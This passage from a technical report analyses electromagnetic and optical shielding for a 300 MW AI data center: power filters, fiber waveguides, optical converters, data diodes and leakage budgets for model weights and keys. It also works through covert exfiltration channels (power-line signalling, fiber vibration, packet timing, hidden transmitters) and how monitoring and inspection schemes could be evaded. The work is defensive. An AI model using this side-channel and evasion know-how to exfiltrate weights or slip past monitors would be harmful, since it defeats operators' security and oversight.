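| 480 V with filters and isolation transformers | about 900 | Nearly all slow changes |
| 34.5 kV with transformers inside | about 27 | Nearly all slow changes |
| Motor-generators with insulating shafts | none | Slow changes, with faster ones reduced |
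| Double-conversion supplies with batteries | as for 480 V | Few, if the batteries hold the input steady |
| Generators inside the fence | depends on voltage | None, if there is no grid connection |
| 800 V direct current | about 630 at 1,200 A each | Nearly all, unless the supply includes storage |

In a motor-generator set, a motor outside the shield can turn a generator inside it through a shaft made of glass fiber and resin. No metal crosses the wall, so signals have no conducted path. But the insulating shaft needs a hole in the shield, and that hole acts as a waveguide, which lets through radio waves above its cutoff frequency.

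Suppose ten motor-generator sets each transmit 30 MW through an insulating shaft at 1,800 revolutions per minute, which requires a torque of about 159,000 newton-meters per shaft. If the shaft material can safely bear a shear stress of 50 megapascals, a solid shaft must be about 250 mm in diameter. If the material has a relative permittivity of 4.5, the tube around the shaft has a cutoff frequency of only about 0.33 GHz, and higher frequencies could leak out through the shaft. A shaft narrow enough to block 10 GHz would be about 8 mm in diameter and could transmit only about a kilowatt.

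The generators could instead go in their own shielded room, but the cables from there to the computers would again need filters. Two machines in series, each 98 percent efficient, would also lose about 12 MW. The idea is more practical for a small secure room than for this hall, and no design at this scale appears to be public.

Double-conversion uninterruptible power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, which can charge a battery, and then back into alternating current. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) recommend them for protecting equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. That advice concerns incoming energy and is not evidence that the supplies stop outgoing signals.

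The battery doesn't automatically hide changes in the load from the grid, because in normal operation the input converter draws whatever power the computers need. Wires and stray capacitance can also carry high-frequency signals around the converters, and the converters' own switching adds noise, so the hall would still need filters.

If gas turbines inside the guarded site supply all the power, no electrical conductor has to leave the site. The filters would then protect mainly against someone who had already reached the generators or the cables. At 40 percent efficiency, generating 300 MW takes about 20 cubic meters of natural gas a second, so the gas supplier could still see large, slow changes in power use from its meter. A backup grid connection restores the electrical path out of the site whenever it is in use.

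The Alaskan power plant sends power into its shielded building and then back out to chillers and heating systems, so more power lines cross the shield and need filters. An AI hall can avoid these extra crossings by supplying its outdoor cooling equipment from a separate switchboard outside the shield.

Nvidia announced an 800-volt direct-current design for AI data centers in 2025, for racks planned from 2027. The hall would need 375,000 amperes on each of two conductors, which would take 313 filters per conductor at 1,200 amperes each. Direct current drives no steady reactive current through capacitors, so the filters could use larger capacitors. The converters would stand outside the shield, so their grid-side harmonics would not pass through the filters.

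Astrodyne TDI lists one- and two-line filters for direct current up to 1,600 amperes, but the voltages it gives are for alternating current. In NAVFAC's insulation tests, a filter rated for 277 volts of alternating current has to withstand about 1,160 volts, and a direct-current filter has to withstand 2.5 times its rated voltage. That is 1,000 volts if the two conductors are at plus and minus 400 volts to ground, but 2,000 volts if one is grounded and the other is at 800. An existing 277-volt filter might therefore suit the first system but not the second. The manufacturer would have to confirm this, since capacitors age differently under a constant voltage.

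### Hiding the load changes that filters pass

Filters let through the timing and rhythm of a training run, along with slow load changes caused by pauses to save the model and large hardware failures. If the hall's load swung between 200 and 300 MW, the current at 34.5 kV would change by about 1,670 amperes per phase, which anyone with access to the substation's meters could see.

A battery can hide such a swing if its controller keeps the power drawn from the grid constant at 250 MW. The energy it needs depends on how long each change lasts:

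- At five swings a second, the battery has to absorb or supply 50 MW for a tenth of a second, or 5 megajoules (1.4 kilowatt-hours).
- If the load fell from 300 to 200 MW for an hour while the grid kept supplying 300 MW, the battery would have to absorb 100 megawatt-hours.

Smoothing fast changes therefore takes powerful equipment but little storage, while smoothing long ones takes a very large battery. The operator could instead keep the hall's draw constant by burning unused power in resistors, but holding it at 300 MW when the average load was 250 MW would waste an average of 50 MW. Control also has to be accurate, because even if the battery canceled 99 percent of the swing, a change of 1 MW, or about 17 amperes per phase, would remain.

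A motor-generator's spinning mass has a similar but weaker effect. The grid holds a synchronous motor near a fixed speed, as if by a spring, and the machine can oscillate around that speed, typically once or twice a second. For a motor-generator with a natural frequency of 1.5 Hz, a 5 Hz load change would reach the grid at about a tenth of its original size. Much slower changes would pass almost unaltered, and changes near 1.5 Hz could grow.

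The battery can stand outside the shield if it is inside the guarded site. That avoids extra penetrations, although someone with access to the cables between the battery and the hall could still measure the load.

MIRI proposes adding random noise to each power cable. A sensor that receives a copy of the noise can subtract it and check what remains for hidden transmissions. MIRI estimates that this would limit a covert signal in the filter's pass band to tens of bits per second per cable, but it hasn't demonstrated the system on a power feed. At 20 bits per second each, 600 separate circuits could carry 12,000 bits per second. Masking a 100 MW swing would also require an enormous amount of noise, so the method suits small deliberate signals better than changes in the whole hall's load.

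Filters pass slow changes in the load, so the power conditioning that Thiergart and colleagues require in the SL5 draft makes sense only if it includes storage, on-site generation or some other way to keep the load steady.

No operator or manufacturer appears to have published a complete design or test for a TEMPEST power entry of even tens of megawatts. For the 300 MW hall, the most practical starting point is probably a half-megawatt circuit with its own filters and isolation transformer, because the designer can build one with existing kinds of equipment and repeat it about 600 times. NAVFAC recommends testing welding and penetrations on a trial cube 2.4 meters on each side before building very large or complex shields. A larger trial could include one complete power circuit running real servers at full load, so that the operator could check whether the harmonics are low enough to avoid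 derating and measure how much signal escapes at 14 kHz before ordering hundreds of filters.

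## Bringing data in by fiber only

Glass fiber is an electrical insulator, so the fields in a shielded hall can't drive a current along it and out through the wall. A fiber link therefore needs no filter, only a small hole built as a waveguide below cutoff. In its pulse specification, NAVFAC tells designers to convert voice and data lines to fiber before they reach the shield. Signals can still travel through the fiber as light, so the optical path needs its own defenses.

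### Why copper data lines are hard to filter

A power filter can separate the supply current from unwanted signals because their frequencies differ, but on a fast data line the frequencies of the data and the unwanted signals overlap. 10-gigabit Ethernet over copper uses frequencies up to about 400 MHz. NAVFAC's pulse specification requires signal-line filters to provide 100 dB of attenuation from 14 kHz to 10 GHz, and its TEMPEST specification requires at least 60 dB over the same default range. A filter that met either requirement would block the data. Letting the data through would also let out any emanation below 400 MHz.

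Slow signals can pass through such a filter if they stay below 14 kHz. If the signal has 10,000 times the power of the noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem limits the line to about 186 kilobits per second. That is enough for a telephone call or an alarm, but a single 400-gigabit-per-second optical link carries about two million times as much.

Light avoids the conflict because its frequency is so high. The 1,310-nanometer light common in data centers has a frequency of about 229 THz, more than 12,000 times the 18 GHz upper limit of the TEMPEST shielding requirement. A metal tube can therefore block everything up to 18 GHz and still let the light through.

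### The tube in the wall

The builder welds a narrow metal tube to the shield and threads the fiber cable through it. NAVFAC's five-diameter rule also applies to this tube. The glass and plastic in the cable lower the tube's cutoff frequency, as water does, by an amount that depends on how much of the tube they fill. The pulse specification requires a specific design for any tube that contains such material.

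Patton's *FiberPlex WGF Waveguide Filters* lists ready-made inserts with several bores, each acting as a separate tube. Two models, one with six bores and one with twelve, have a cutoff of 27 GHz, which corresponds to a bore about 6.5 mm wide. Another model has a 9.5 mm bore and a listed cutoff of 18.5 GHz, which matches the formula for an empty tube.

The table shows how much a cable could change these figures. It assumes that each bore is five diameters long and, in the worst case, completely filled with plastic and glass that have an average relative permittivity of 3. A real cable leaves some air around it, so the bore's performance should fall between the empty and filled values.

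| Listed cutoff | Bore width | Empty, at 18 GHz | Filled, at 10 GHz | Filled, at 18 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 GHz | 9.5 mm | 37 dB | 56 dB | none |
| 27 GHz | 6.5 mm | 119 dB | 123 dB | none |
| 31.4 GHz | 5.6 mm | 131 dB | 133 dB | 19 dB |
| 44.2 GHz | 4.0 mm | 146 dB | 147 dB | 113 dB |

A 27 GHz bore is therefore a safe choice for a hall that must block signals up to 10 GHz. For the TEMPEST specification's 18 GHz limit, a designer should choose the narrowest bore or test the insert with the intended cable in place. Patton advertises more than 100 dB of attenuation up to 40 GHz for its 44.2 GHz model, but that can't be true of a tightly packed bore, because a completely filled bore of that width would have a cutoff of only about 25.5 GHz.

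Fiber connectors are usually wider than the bores. Patton's 27 GHz inserts have a center plug that an installer can remove to pass the connectors through, then replace once each cable is in its slot. ETS-Lindgren's *Waveguide Filter (Fiber Optic Applications)* describes a similar product with up to 100 dB of shielding at 18 GHz. The plug has to make good electrical contact when it goes back in, so a tester should measure the insert's shielding after the last cable is in place.

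Data needs far less wall space than power or cooling. A cable about 3 mm thick can hold 12 fibers, so an insert with twelve bores can carry 144. If each link uses one fiber in each direction and runs at 400 gigabits per second, the insert can carry about 29 terabits per second each way.

### Metal inside the cable

Many fiber cables contain metal. Steel wires take the strain when a crew pulls the cable through a duct, steel or aluminum armor protects it from digging and rodents, and a copper tracer wire helps workers find it underground. Any of these can ruin the shielding at the penetration, because metal running through the tube carries signals out at any frequency.

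NAVFAC's ban on conductors in waveguides covers any metal in a fiber cable, but installers can still run such a cable through by mistake because the metal doesn't affect its optical performance. Non-metallic cables use aramid yarn or glass-reinforced plastic rods for strength. If the outdoor route needs armor, the installer can end the armored cable in a box outside the hall and splice its fibers to a non-metallic cable that passes through the shield.

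Stripping the metal back only as far as the wall leaves little room for error. If a loose strand reaches two diameters (13 mm in a bore with a 27 GHz cutoff) into a tube of the minimum length, the attenuation at frequencies far below cutoff falls from about 160 to 96 dB.

Physical protection for the cable can also reintroduce metal at the wall. Thiergart and colleagues require a protected distribution system, with hardened conduit and alarmed carriers, for all traffic that leaves the Red Zone from systems handling the weights, even if it is encrypted. If the conduit is steel and touches the shield, it needs an insulating gap like the one in a coolant pipe. The fiber is easy to reach at that gap, so the gap should be in a locked and alarmed space.

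### Telephones, fire alarms and building controls

NAVFAC requires a filter for every wire that crosses the shield, including those for telephones, alarms, lighting and ventilation controls. These signals are slow enough to filter, but a large hall has many of them. A thousand sensors with two wires each would need 2,000 filters. If a unit inside the hall collected 100 readings a second from each sensor, at 32 bits per reading, the total would be only 3.2 megabits per second, which one fiber can easily carry.

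Filters can also cause false ground-fault readings in fire alarms. Many alarm panels check whether a damaged wire is touching ground by measuring the resistance between their circuits and the building's ground. Current through a filter's capacitors and drain resistors registers as current through damaged insulation.

Suppose a panel reports a fault when a circuit's resistance to ground falls below 50,000 ohms, and each filter has a 500,000-ohm resistor to ground. One filtered wire would not trigger an alarm, but twelve in parallel would, because their combined resistance would be about 42,000 ohms. If the panel tests with a changing voltage, the filters' capacitors also draw current. Switching off fault detection would stop the false alarms but hide real damage. NAVFAC advises against filters on these circuits and recommends a fiber connection through the shield.

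Electrical signals need a converter on each side of the wall so that only glass crosses it. Unlike an ordinary telephone line, fiber doesn't carry useful power, so each converter inside the hall needs electricity from the hall's filtered supply. Converters for fire alarms also need batteries. At a door, the card reader can stay outside and send its signal by fiber to a lock controller inside. People in the hall must still be able to get out if that link fails.

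The SL5 draft's rule that all equipment must use wired connections doesn't by itself produce a fiber-only hall, because copper wiring also meets it.

### What the light can still carry

MIRI lists several ways tampered equipment could hide information in an optical link that seems to carry only approved data. The equipment could add light at a wavelength the defender's monitor doesn't detect, change the light's polarization (the direction in which its electric field vibrates), or slightly alter when each data packet leaves. Encrypting the approved data doesn't stop any of these methods.

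Vibration is a less obvious path. Tiny irregularities in glass scatter a little light back toward its source, and stretching the fiber changes the phase of that light. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end of the fiber sends in laser light and analyzes what returns to measure vibration at many points along the cable. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* (Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that work on installed telecom cables, including one that lets sensing and data share a fiber.

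Airborne sound can reach the glass too. In *Event-based Speckle Interrogation for High-Bandwidth Multi-point Optical Fiber Sensing* (2025), researchers laid a fiber across two plastic boxes and played trumpet recordings inside them. They reconstructed the sound from the fiber and could tell the two boxes apart. But the speakers were only about 10 cm from the center of each box, and the boxes amplified the sound, so the test is weak evidence about a cable in a noisy computer hall.

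MIRI expects that a purpose-built system could send megabits per second by vibrating a fiber. It cites a commercial instrument that detects vibrations up to 50 kHz, and infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB for a sound source 2 meters away. Those figures give a limit of about 415 kilobits per second. A transmitter touching the fiber would avoid roughly 30 dB of loss in the air, which raises the limit to about 910 kilobits per second. Reaching megabits per second would therefore require somewhat better equipment than the instrument MIRI cites.

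A longer fiber reduces the data rate because an instrument that sends one pulse at a time has to wait for the light to return from the far end before it sends the next. For 1 km of fiber, the wait is about 10 microseconds, so the instrument can send 100,000 pulses a second and detect vibrations up to 50 kHz. For 10 km, the limit is 5 kHz, and the data rate falls to a tenth at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

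Awwad and colleagues stress that the results depend on how firmly the fiber is coupled to its cable and surroundings. Mounting the cable loosely on soft supports, away from pumps and fans, should therefore weaken the signal. These measures would do little against a hidden transmitter that touches the cable, so the defender has to interrupt the light to counter one.

### Converting the light to electricity and back

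In May 2026, MIRI proposed that no light from untrusted equipment should leave its enclosure. At the boundary, a receiver turns the incoming light into an electrical signal and reads the data, and a separate laser sends the data onward. The defender controls both devices. The new light doesn't carry over extra wavelengths, changes in polarization or the effects of vibration from the original light.

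MIRI designed this for an international agreement on AI in which inspectors control the converters and monitor a data center whose owner may try to cheat. In a hall built to protect model weights, the operator would control the converters and treat its own servers as possibly compromised.

The cost depends on how much data crosses the boundary. MIRI bases its estimates on a pod, a group of eight server racks:

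- **Inference (running a finished model):** If the pod has everything it needs to run the model, serving customers takes only single-digit gigabits per second. A handful of transceivers, which send and receive light, is enough, each working at 200 or 400 gigabits per second.
- **Pre-training (the first and largest stage of training):** Pods constantly exchange results, so each pod needs hundreds of high-performance transceivers. MIRI expects these to cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers.

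The pre-training estimate may undercount the transceivers, but the cost range seems reasonable. The pod in MIRI's example has 576 processors. If each had one link leaving the pod, with a transceiver facing each way, the pod would need 1,152 transceivers. At $1,000 each, they would cost about $1.2 million, or 3.6 percent of the $32 million MIRI assumes for the racks.

An operator that shields the whole hall would need far fewer converters, because pods inside could exchange data without crossing the shield. Only the links to the outside would need them. If the operator instead shielded each rack, as the SL5 draft proposes for systems that handle the weights, the links between racks would cross a shield too.

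The whole converter should be inside the hall, close to the wall, with only its outgoing fiber in the tube. Its two transceivers are electrically connected, so mounting one on each side of the wall would put copper through the shield. Keeping the converter near the wall also shortens the fiber inside the hall that someone outside could use to sense vibration.

Conversion alone doesn't remove information in the timing of packets. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests sending the data onward in batches or at random intervals. For example, a converter could release a fixed-size block every 10 milliseconds and fill any unused space with meaningless data, so the blocks would leave at the same rate however busy the servers were. At 400 gigabits per second, the converter would have to store about 500 megabytes. A chatbot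 user would hardly notice the average delay of 5 milliseconds, but it could seriously slow a training run spread across several halls.

An attacker can also hide information in the data itself, such as in little-used parts of packet headers. Cankaya cites NetWarden, a system from Rice University that uses a programmable network switch to remove hidden signals from headers and timing. For defense against a state, he would prefer a device with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has yet built. The converter is also a target because its transceivers contain complex processors. To check it, he proposes splitting its output so that the sender can compare that output with the original data.

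MIRI's cheaper alternative is a passive tap, which diverts a little of the light to a sensor. An optical switch can connect one sensor to many fibers in turn, and the defender can keep the sensor's exact sensitivity secret. This may deter a country that can't risk being caught breaking an agreement. It is less useful against a thief who needs to succeed only once, because a tap can detect a hidden signal but doesn't block it.

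### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. An ordinary optical link has a transmitter and a receiver at both ends, but in Cankaya's design the sending end has a laser and no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through only toward the receiving end. Isolators work only over a limited range of wavelengths, so he adds splitters that let the defender watch for any light traveling backward.

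An isolator also helps against vibration sensing from outside. It blocks the incoming sensing light on a fiber that carries data out of the hall, and the returning scattered light on a fiber that carries data in.

A diode's direction determines what it protects. An inward link can bring in software and training data without letting the weights out, while an outward link can report temperatures without letting an outsider send commands. An AI service needs both because questions come in and answers go out, and a diode on the outward link cannot stop weights from leaving among the answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also require hardware that limits the outgoing data rate.

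One-way links complicate ordinary networking because the receiver can't request retransmission of lost data. At 10 gigabits per second, an error rate of one bit in a trillion produces an error about every 100 seconds. The sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to correct errors on its own.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that combine data diodes with strict separation between parts of the system and mathematically verified rules for communication between them. RAND concludes that operators could build such centers now with proven technology. But connectivity would be limited and the software fixed, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

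Building controls are a simpler place to start. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that a global data center operator is exploring data diodes as part of a system to track spare power and cooling capacity across its sites. In a shielded hall, one outward link could send temperatures to the cooling plant, and a separate inward link could send pump failure alarms to the computers.

An attacker can hide data even in the last digits of temperature readings. A thousand sensors that each send a 16-bit reading every second produce 16,000 bits per second. If a trusted device rounds each reading to one of 32 levels and sends it once a minute, the total falls to about 83 bits per second, which is still enough to track gradual temperature changes for the cooling plant. Sudden failures would need a separate alarm signal.

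## How much leakage to allow at the penetrations

The acceptable amount of leakage depends on the secret and the attacker. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking 70 gigabytes of model weights would take about three and a half years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only a twentieth of a second. The SL5 draft calls for TEMPEST protection against foreign spies, while MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits per second from a country trying to cheat secretly on an AI agreement.

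### From decibels to bits per second

The Shannon–Hartley theorem turns the strength of a leak into a maximum data rate:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

A channel can carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A power-line filter has to leave some bandwidth open to pass the supply current. If 10 kHz is open and the signal is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry up to 10,000 × log₂(2), or 10 kilobits per second. If the signal is 20 dB stronger than the noise, the limit is 10,000 × log₂(101), or about 67 kilobits per second.

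MIRI considers a unit of eight server racks fed by 64 power cables. An attacker who could read every cable separately could receive at most 640 kilobits per second if the signal were as strong as the noise, or 4.3 megabits per second if it were 20 dB stronger.

| Secret | At 5 kilobits per second | One cable at 20 dB | 64 cables at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.05 seconds | 4 milliseconds | under 0.1 milliseconds |
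| 1 megabyte of source code | 27 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 70 gigabytes of weights | 3.5 years | 97 days | 36 hours |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 51 years | 3.8 years | 22 days |

Real transmitters are slower than the theorem allows, but a thief may not need the whole file. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights notes that models often still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. It advises operators to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the stored file. On that assumption, the useful part of the 70-gigabyte model would leak in about four months at 5 kilobits per second.

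Extra shielding cuts the data rate by a larger fraction when the signal is already weaker than the noise. When the signal is far stronger than the noise, another 10 dB of shielding removes only about 3.3 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. When it is far weaker, the theorem simplifies to C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/N, and another 10 dB cuts the rate to a tenth.

Suppose someone hides a one-milliwatt radio transmitter in a server and listens at about 1 GHz from 100 meters away. With simple antennas, a band at least 1 MHz wide and only thermal noise, 60 dB of shielding would allow up to 21 kilobits per second. With 100 dB, which MIRI reports for some enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106, the limit would be about 2 bits per second. The extra 40 dB would raise the minimum time to steal 70 gigabytes from ten months to more than 8,000 years, but a cryptographic key could still leak in about two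 minutes.

### What the SL5 draft protects

Thiergart and colleagues chose shielded Red Zones and NSA 94-106 racks to withstand a state that spends years on the attack and needs to succeed only once, however many times it fails.

The draft also covers secrets much smaller than the weights, including cryptographic keys, research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. A leakage limit of a few kilobits per second would do little to protect any of these.

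Encryption keys are a particular problem because they can unlock a much larger secret. When a transfer of weights would exceed the network's outgoing limit, the SL5 draft requires staff to move the data on encrypted physical media. A thief who copied one of those drives would need only the key to read the weights.

RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel (any unintended physical signal), but warns that a side channel can still reveal a key. It cites researchers who used about $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

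Shielding alone can't guarantee that a key stays secret, because a leak of just one bit every 34 hours would reveal a 256-bit key within a year. Keys therefore need protection inside the chip as well. Thiergart and colleagues require a dedicated secure element that the host computer can't read, and RAND's measures for SL5 include adding noise and time delays to hide what the hardware is doing. Shielding still makes a spy's task harder, especially when the key leaks through a faint, accidental signal.

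The SL5 draft's hardware cap on outgoing data already serves as a leakage budget for the weights, because it would make stealing them take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap or the attenuation of the racks.

An operator should set the leakage limit and the network cap together. A network cap of 1 kilobit per second achieves little if the power cables can carry 640. RAND's example for Security Level 4, one level below SL5, limits total outgoing network traffic per year to 5 percent of the size of the weights. That is about 12.7 kilobits per second for a one-terabyte model but only 890 bits per second for a 70-gigabyte one. RAND wrote the limit for network connections and wants more research on the right threshold. But a leak through a pipe or power cable can carry out the same data, so it should count toward the same total.

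### Why MIRI accepts a few kilobits per second

MIRI's proposal is meant to verify an international agreement, not to prevent ordinary espionage. The data center's owner is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats only if the risk of detection is low. The owner loses if it is caught even once, so inspectors can keep adding ways to detect cheating and don't need any one of them to be perfect.

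Besides preventing theft, the inspectors need to stop the owner from secretly training a model or running one that it hasn't declared. Training across several units usually requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, so a link of a few kilobits per second is useless for it. MIRI considers such a link almost useless for secretly running a model across several units too, particularly if inspectors also wipe the computers' memory periodically.

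MIRI combines inspections, metal enclosures, radio jammers and sensors. It expresses their combined effect as a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio:

S/N ≤ (P × a) / J

P is the strongest signal the cheat can send undetected, a is the fraction that gets through the metal, and J is the jammer's noise power. Limiting a 1 GHz band to 1 kilobit per second requires aP/J to be about −62 dB. For example, the metal could weaken the signal by 30 dB and the jammer be 32 dB stronger than the original signal.

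Sharing the work this way simplifies construction. MIRI's enclosure is sheet metal on at least five sides, and metal sheets under the racks may be enough for the floor. Cables, water and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and honeycomb mesh adds attenuation. MIRI chose this design because an AI unit's airflow, power cables and fiber links would need complex treatment to reach the attenuation specified in NSA 94-106.

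The sensors monitor for hidden transmitters and subtract the jammer's known noise. MIRI cites a demonstration with ordinary radios that removed 39 dB of noise. If a hidden transmitter's signal had to stay 39 dB below the jammer to avoid detection, it could still carry up to about 180 kilobits per second across 1 GHz, according to the theorem. The other 23 dB would have to come from metal shielding or better detection, for example averaging the sensors' readings over a longer time.

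MIRI's formula applies to a receiver hidden in a neighboring unit that has its own jammer, but not to a spy outside the hall, because the shielding weakens the signal and the indoor jammer's noise by the same factor. To stop that spy, either the jammer has to overwhelm the signal without help from the shielding, or the shielding has to push the signal below the noise outside.

Detection is also less useful against espionage, because a sensor can't find a spy who only listens to accidental signals. It may find a hidden transmitter, but perhaps only after the transmitter has sent out the key.

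### One budget for the whole hall

MIRI applies its limit, on the order of kilobits per second, to each rack or group of racks. A 300 MW hall with 125-kilowatt racks would have 2,400 racks, or about 300 groups of eight. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second, the hall would leak 1.5 megabits per second.

That total matters when many units hold copies of the same model, as they may when serving customers. Hidden transmitters could each send a different part of the file, leaking 70 gigabytes in about four days. To limit the whole hall to 5 kilobits per second, the operator would have to limit each unit to about 17 bits per second. MIRI estimates that adding noise to a power cable could limit its leakage to tens of bits per second, but one unit has 64 cables.

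The total also depends on where the attacker listens. A spy with a sensor on every cable can receive 64 separate messages. Farther away, the cables join a shared feeder and their signals mix. If each signal is as strong as the noise and the feeder is no noisier than a single cable, 64 unsynchronized signals raise the signal-to-noise ratio to 64:

C = 10,000 × log₂(1 + 64) ≈ 60,000 bits per second

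If the transmitters coordinate so that their signals add exactly in phase, the ratio is 64², or 4,096, and the limit is about 120 kilobits per second. Both figures are far below the 640 kilobits per second available from separate cables. Keeping attackers away from the individual circuits therefore greatly reduces the possible leakage, even with the same filters.

The operator should also decide how long the budget has to last. If a model will lose most of its value in two years, a leak that would take ten years to copy it may be acceptable. This reasoning doesn't apply to a key that protects stored copies of the weights, because a thief can use the key as soon as it arrives.

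### What the cheaper protection would cost

MIRI estimates that materials for its defenses would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the $32 million price of the racks. Materials for a 300 MW hall with 300 units would cost $10.5 million to $45 million.

The estimate comes from a three-week study, and MIRI labels it a work in progress. It assumes mass production for AI data centers around the world, so an operator protecting one hall now would probably pay more.

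Power filters are the main uncertainty. Manufacturers mostly make them by hand to order, and MIRI found their cost in large numbers hard to predict. For its lower figure, MIRI added up the prices of the main components and doubled the total to allow for assembly and testing.

If the whole budget went on filters, it would allow about $550 to $2,300 for each of the 64 cables. A three-phase cable needs at least three filters, so each filter could cost no more than about $180 to $780, with nothing left for metal, jammers or sensors.

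The metal is cheap. MIRI estimates that the raw 1 mm steel for 68 square meters of enclosure costs $310 to $445, and expects fabrication to cost more.

Guards and inspections cost extra. MIRI notes that each inspection that takes apart a sample of ten racks could destroy or disable tens of millions of dollars of hardware. At $4 million a rack, the hardware at risk could total $40 million, nearly as much as the upper estimate for protecting the whole 300 MW hall.

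MIRI's total leaves out the welded seams, waveguides for air and water, closed metal piping and acceptance tests that a fully shielded hall would also need. If full shielding cost ten times MIRI's upper figure, it would come to $1.5 million per unit, or about 4.7 percent of the cost of the racks. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, but it suggests that an operator with very valuable weights shouldn't reject full shielding on price alone. Filter supply and the difficulty of construction could be larger obstacles.

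### Ordinary hardware and planted transmitters

One argument for a looser limit is that ordinary hardware may leak much less than the theorem allows. Guri and colleagues' software reached 10 bits per second at a building's main electrical panel, and at that rate leaking 70 gigabytes would take nearly 1,800 years.

Radio leaks can be much faster. MIRI cites BitJabber, a 2020 demonstration in which software used a computer's standard memory chips as a transmitter. It sent 300 kilobits per second at very close range and 100 kilobits per second through 15 cm of concrete. At the slower rate, sending out 70 gigabytes would take 65 days.

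Even modest shielding should help a lot against this attack. BitJabber's range was about 3 meters with an ordinary metal computer case but more than 8 meters with a glass one. A 60 dB enclosure, which cuts the range in open space by a factor of 1,000, would leave little for a receiver outside the hall to pick up.

The published data rates come from experiments on ordinary computers. AI servers may behave differently, so these rates are weak evidence for a safe upper limit. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy research group IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic or power emissions. The hardware designs are secret, so independent researchers find this hard to check.

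An attacker may also plant a better transmitter than an ordinary server. IAPS warns that someone could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before an operator installs them, and a transmitter hidden this way would sit right beside a penetration. A hidden power-line modem could send megabits per second, so a leakage limit based on ordinary servers would be far too loose.

Both proposals rely on inspections to find such devices. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before critical hardware enters service and at intervals afterward. MIRI would examine a random sample and gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as:

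P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the fraction of altered devices and n is the number inspected. The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered device they examine.

If a tenth of the racks contain hidden transmitters, inspecting ten racks gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If a spy has altered a single rack out of 2,400, the same inspection has about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. A country running a large secret workload would probably have to alter many racks, so sampling suits MIRI's purpose. But a spy may need only one server with access to the right key, so protection against spies has to rely more on shielding.

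### What can wait until after construction

Attenuation is hard to add to a finished hall. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, so its draft starts with the building. IAPS agrees that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option.

MIRI designed its defenses for existing data centers. An operator could put sheet-metal enclosures around groups of racks and add filters as factories produced more of them. MIRI would first address radio leaks from standard components and signals on power lines, because these can carry a lot of data without hidden hardware.

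The two approaches can work together because some parts of the protection are much easier to change than others:

| Part of the hall | Adding it later |
|---|---|
| Jammers and sensors | Fairly easy |
| Converters on data fibers | Fairly easy if there is space near the wall |
| Power filters | Possible if the electrical rooms have space |
| Closed metal piping and narrow water tubes | Requires draining and rebuilding the cooling system |
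| Continuous metal under the racks | Requires moving the racks |

An operator that hasn't settled on a leakage limit could build the floor, walls and pipe entries to the stricter standard and leave room for better filters. The filter cabinets for a 300 MW hall could need about 1,300 square meters, including aisles, and that space would be hard to find later. The operator could postpone jammers and sensors until it knew which attackers and secrets mattered most.

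If the operator postpones the filters, the power cables can carry signals out of an otherwise well-shielded hall until the filters are installed. The operator could use the hall for less sensitive work in the meantime and bring in the protected weights only after testing the finished power entries.

### What other guidance asks for

RAND's 2024 report calls for only limited protection against emanations at Security Level 4 (SL4), which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Devices that hold model weights must not share a room with untrusted equipment, stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space, or be visible through a window. At SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information, along with advanced defenses against side channels.

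Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that the measures for Security Level 3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered very effective and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An operator therefore can't base its leakage budget on expert consensus.

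RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centers uses data diodes and partitions to control the paths meant to carry data. Signals can bypass these controls along a power cable or coolant pipe, so such a center would still need a limit on physical leakage.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training sites and found that data center standards rarely recommend enough control of emanations, except for classified work. It suggests adding AI requirements to an existing set of controls such as NIST's SP 800-53, as the SL5 draft does.

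IAPS recommends a dedicated standard for AI data centers, developed in stages until it can protect against attacks by advanced states. It also recommends that governments fund research on hardening AI chips against side channels. This hardening would particularly help protect cryptographic keys, since chips that leak less information need less shielding in the walls.

NIST has begun work on guidance, but its first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), gives designers no leakage limit, filter rating or pipe size for a shielded hall because it leaves the building and the systems that manage power and cooling to a related project. The draft discusses side channels as a computing problem, for example when customers share the same hardware, and doesn't mention electromagnetic emanations.
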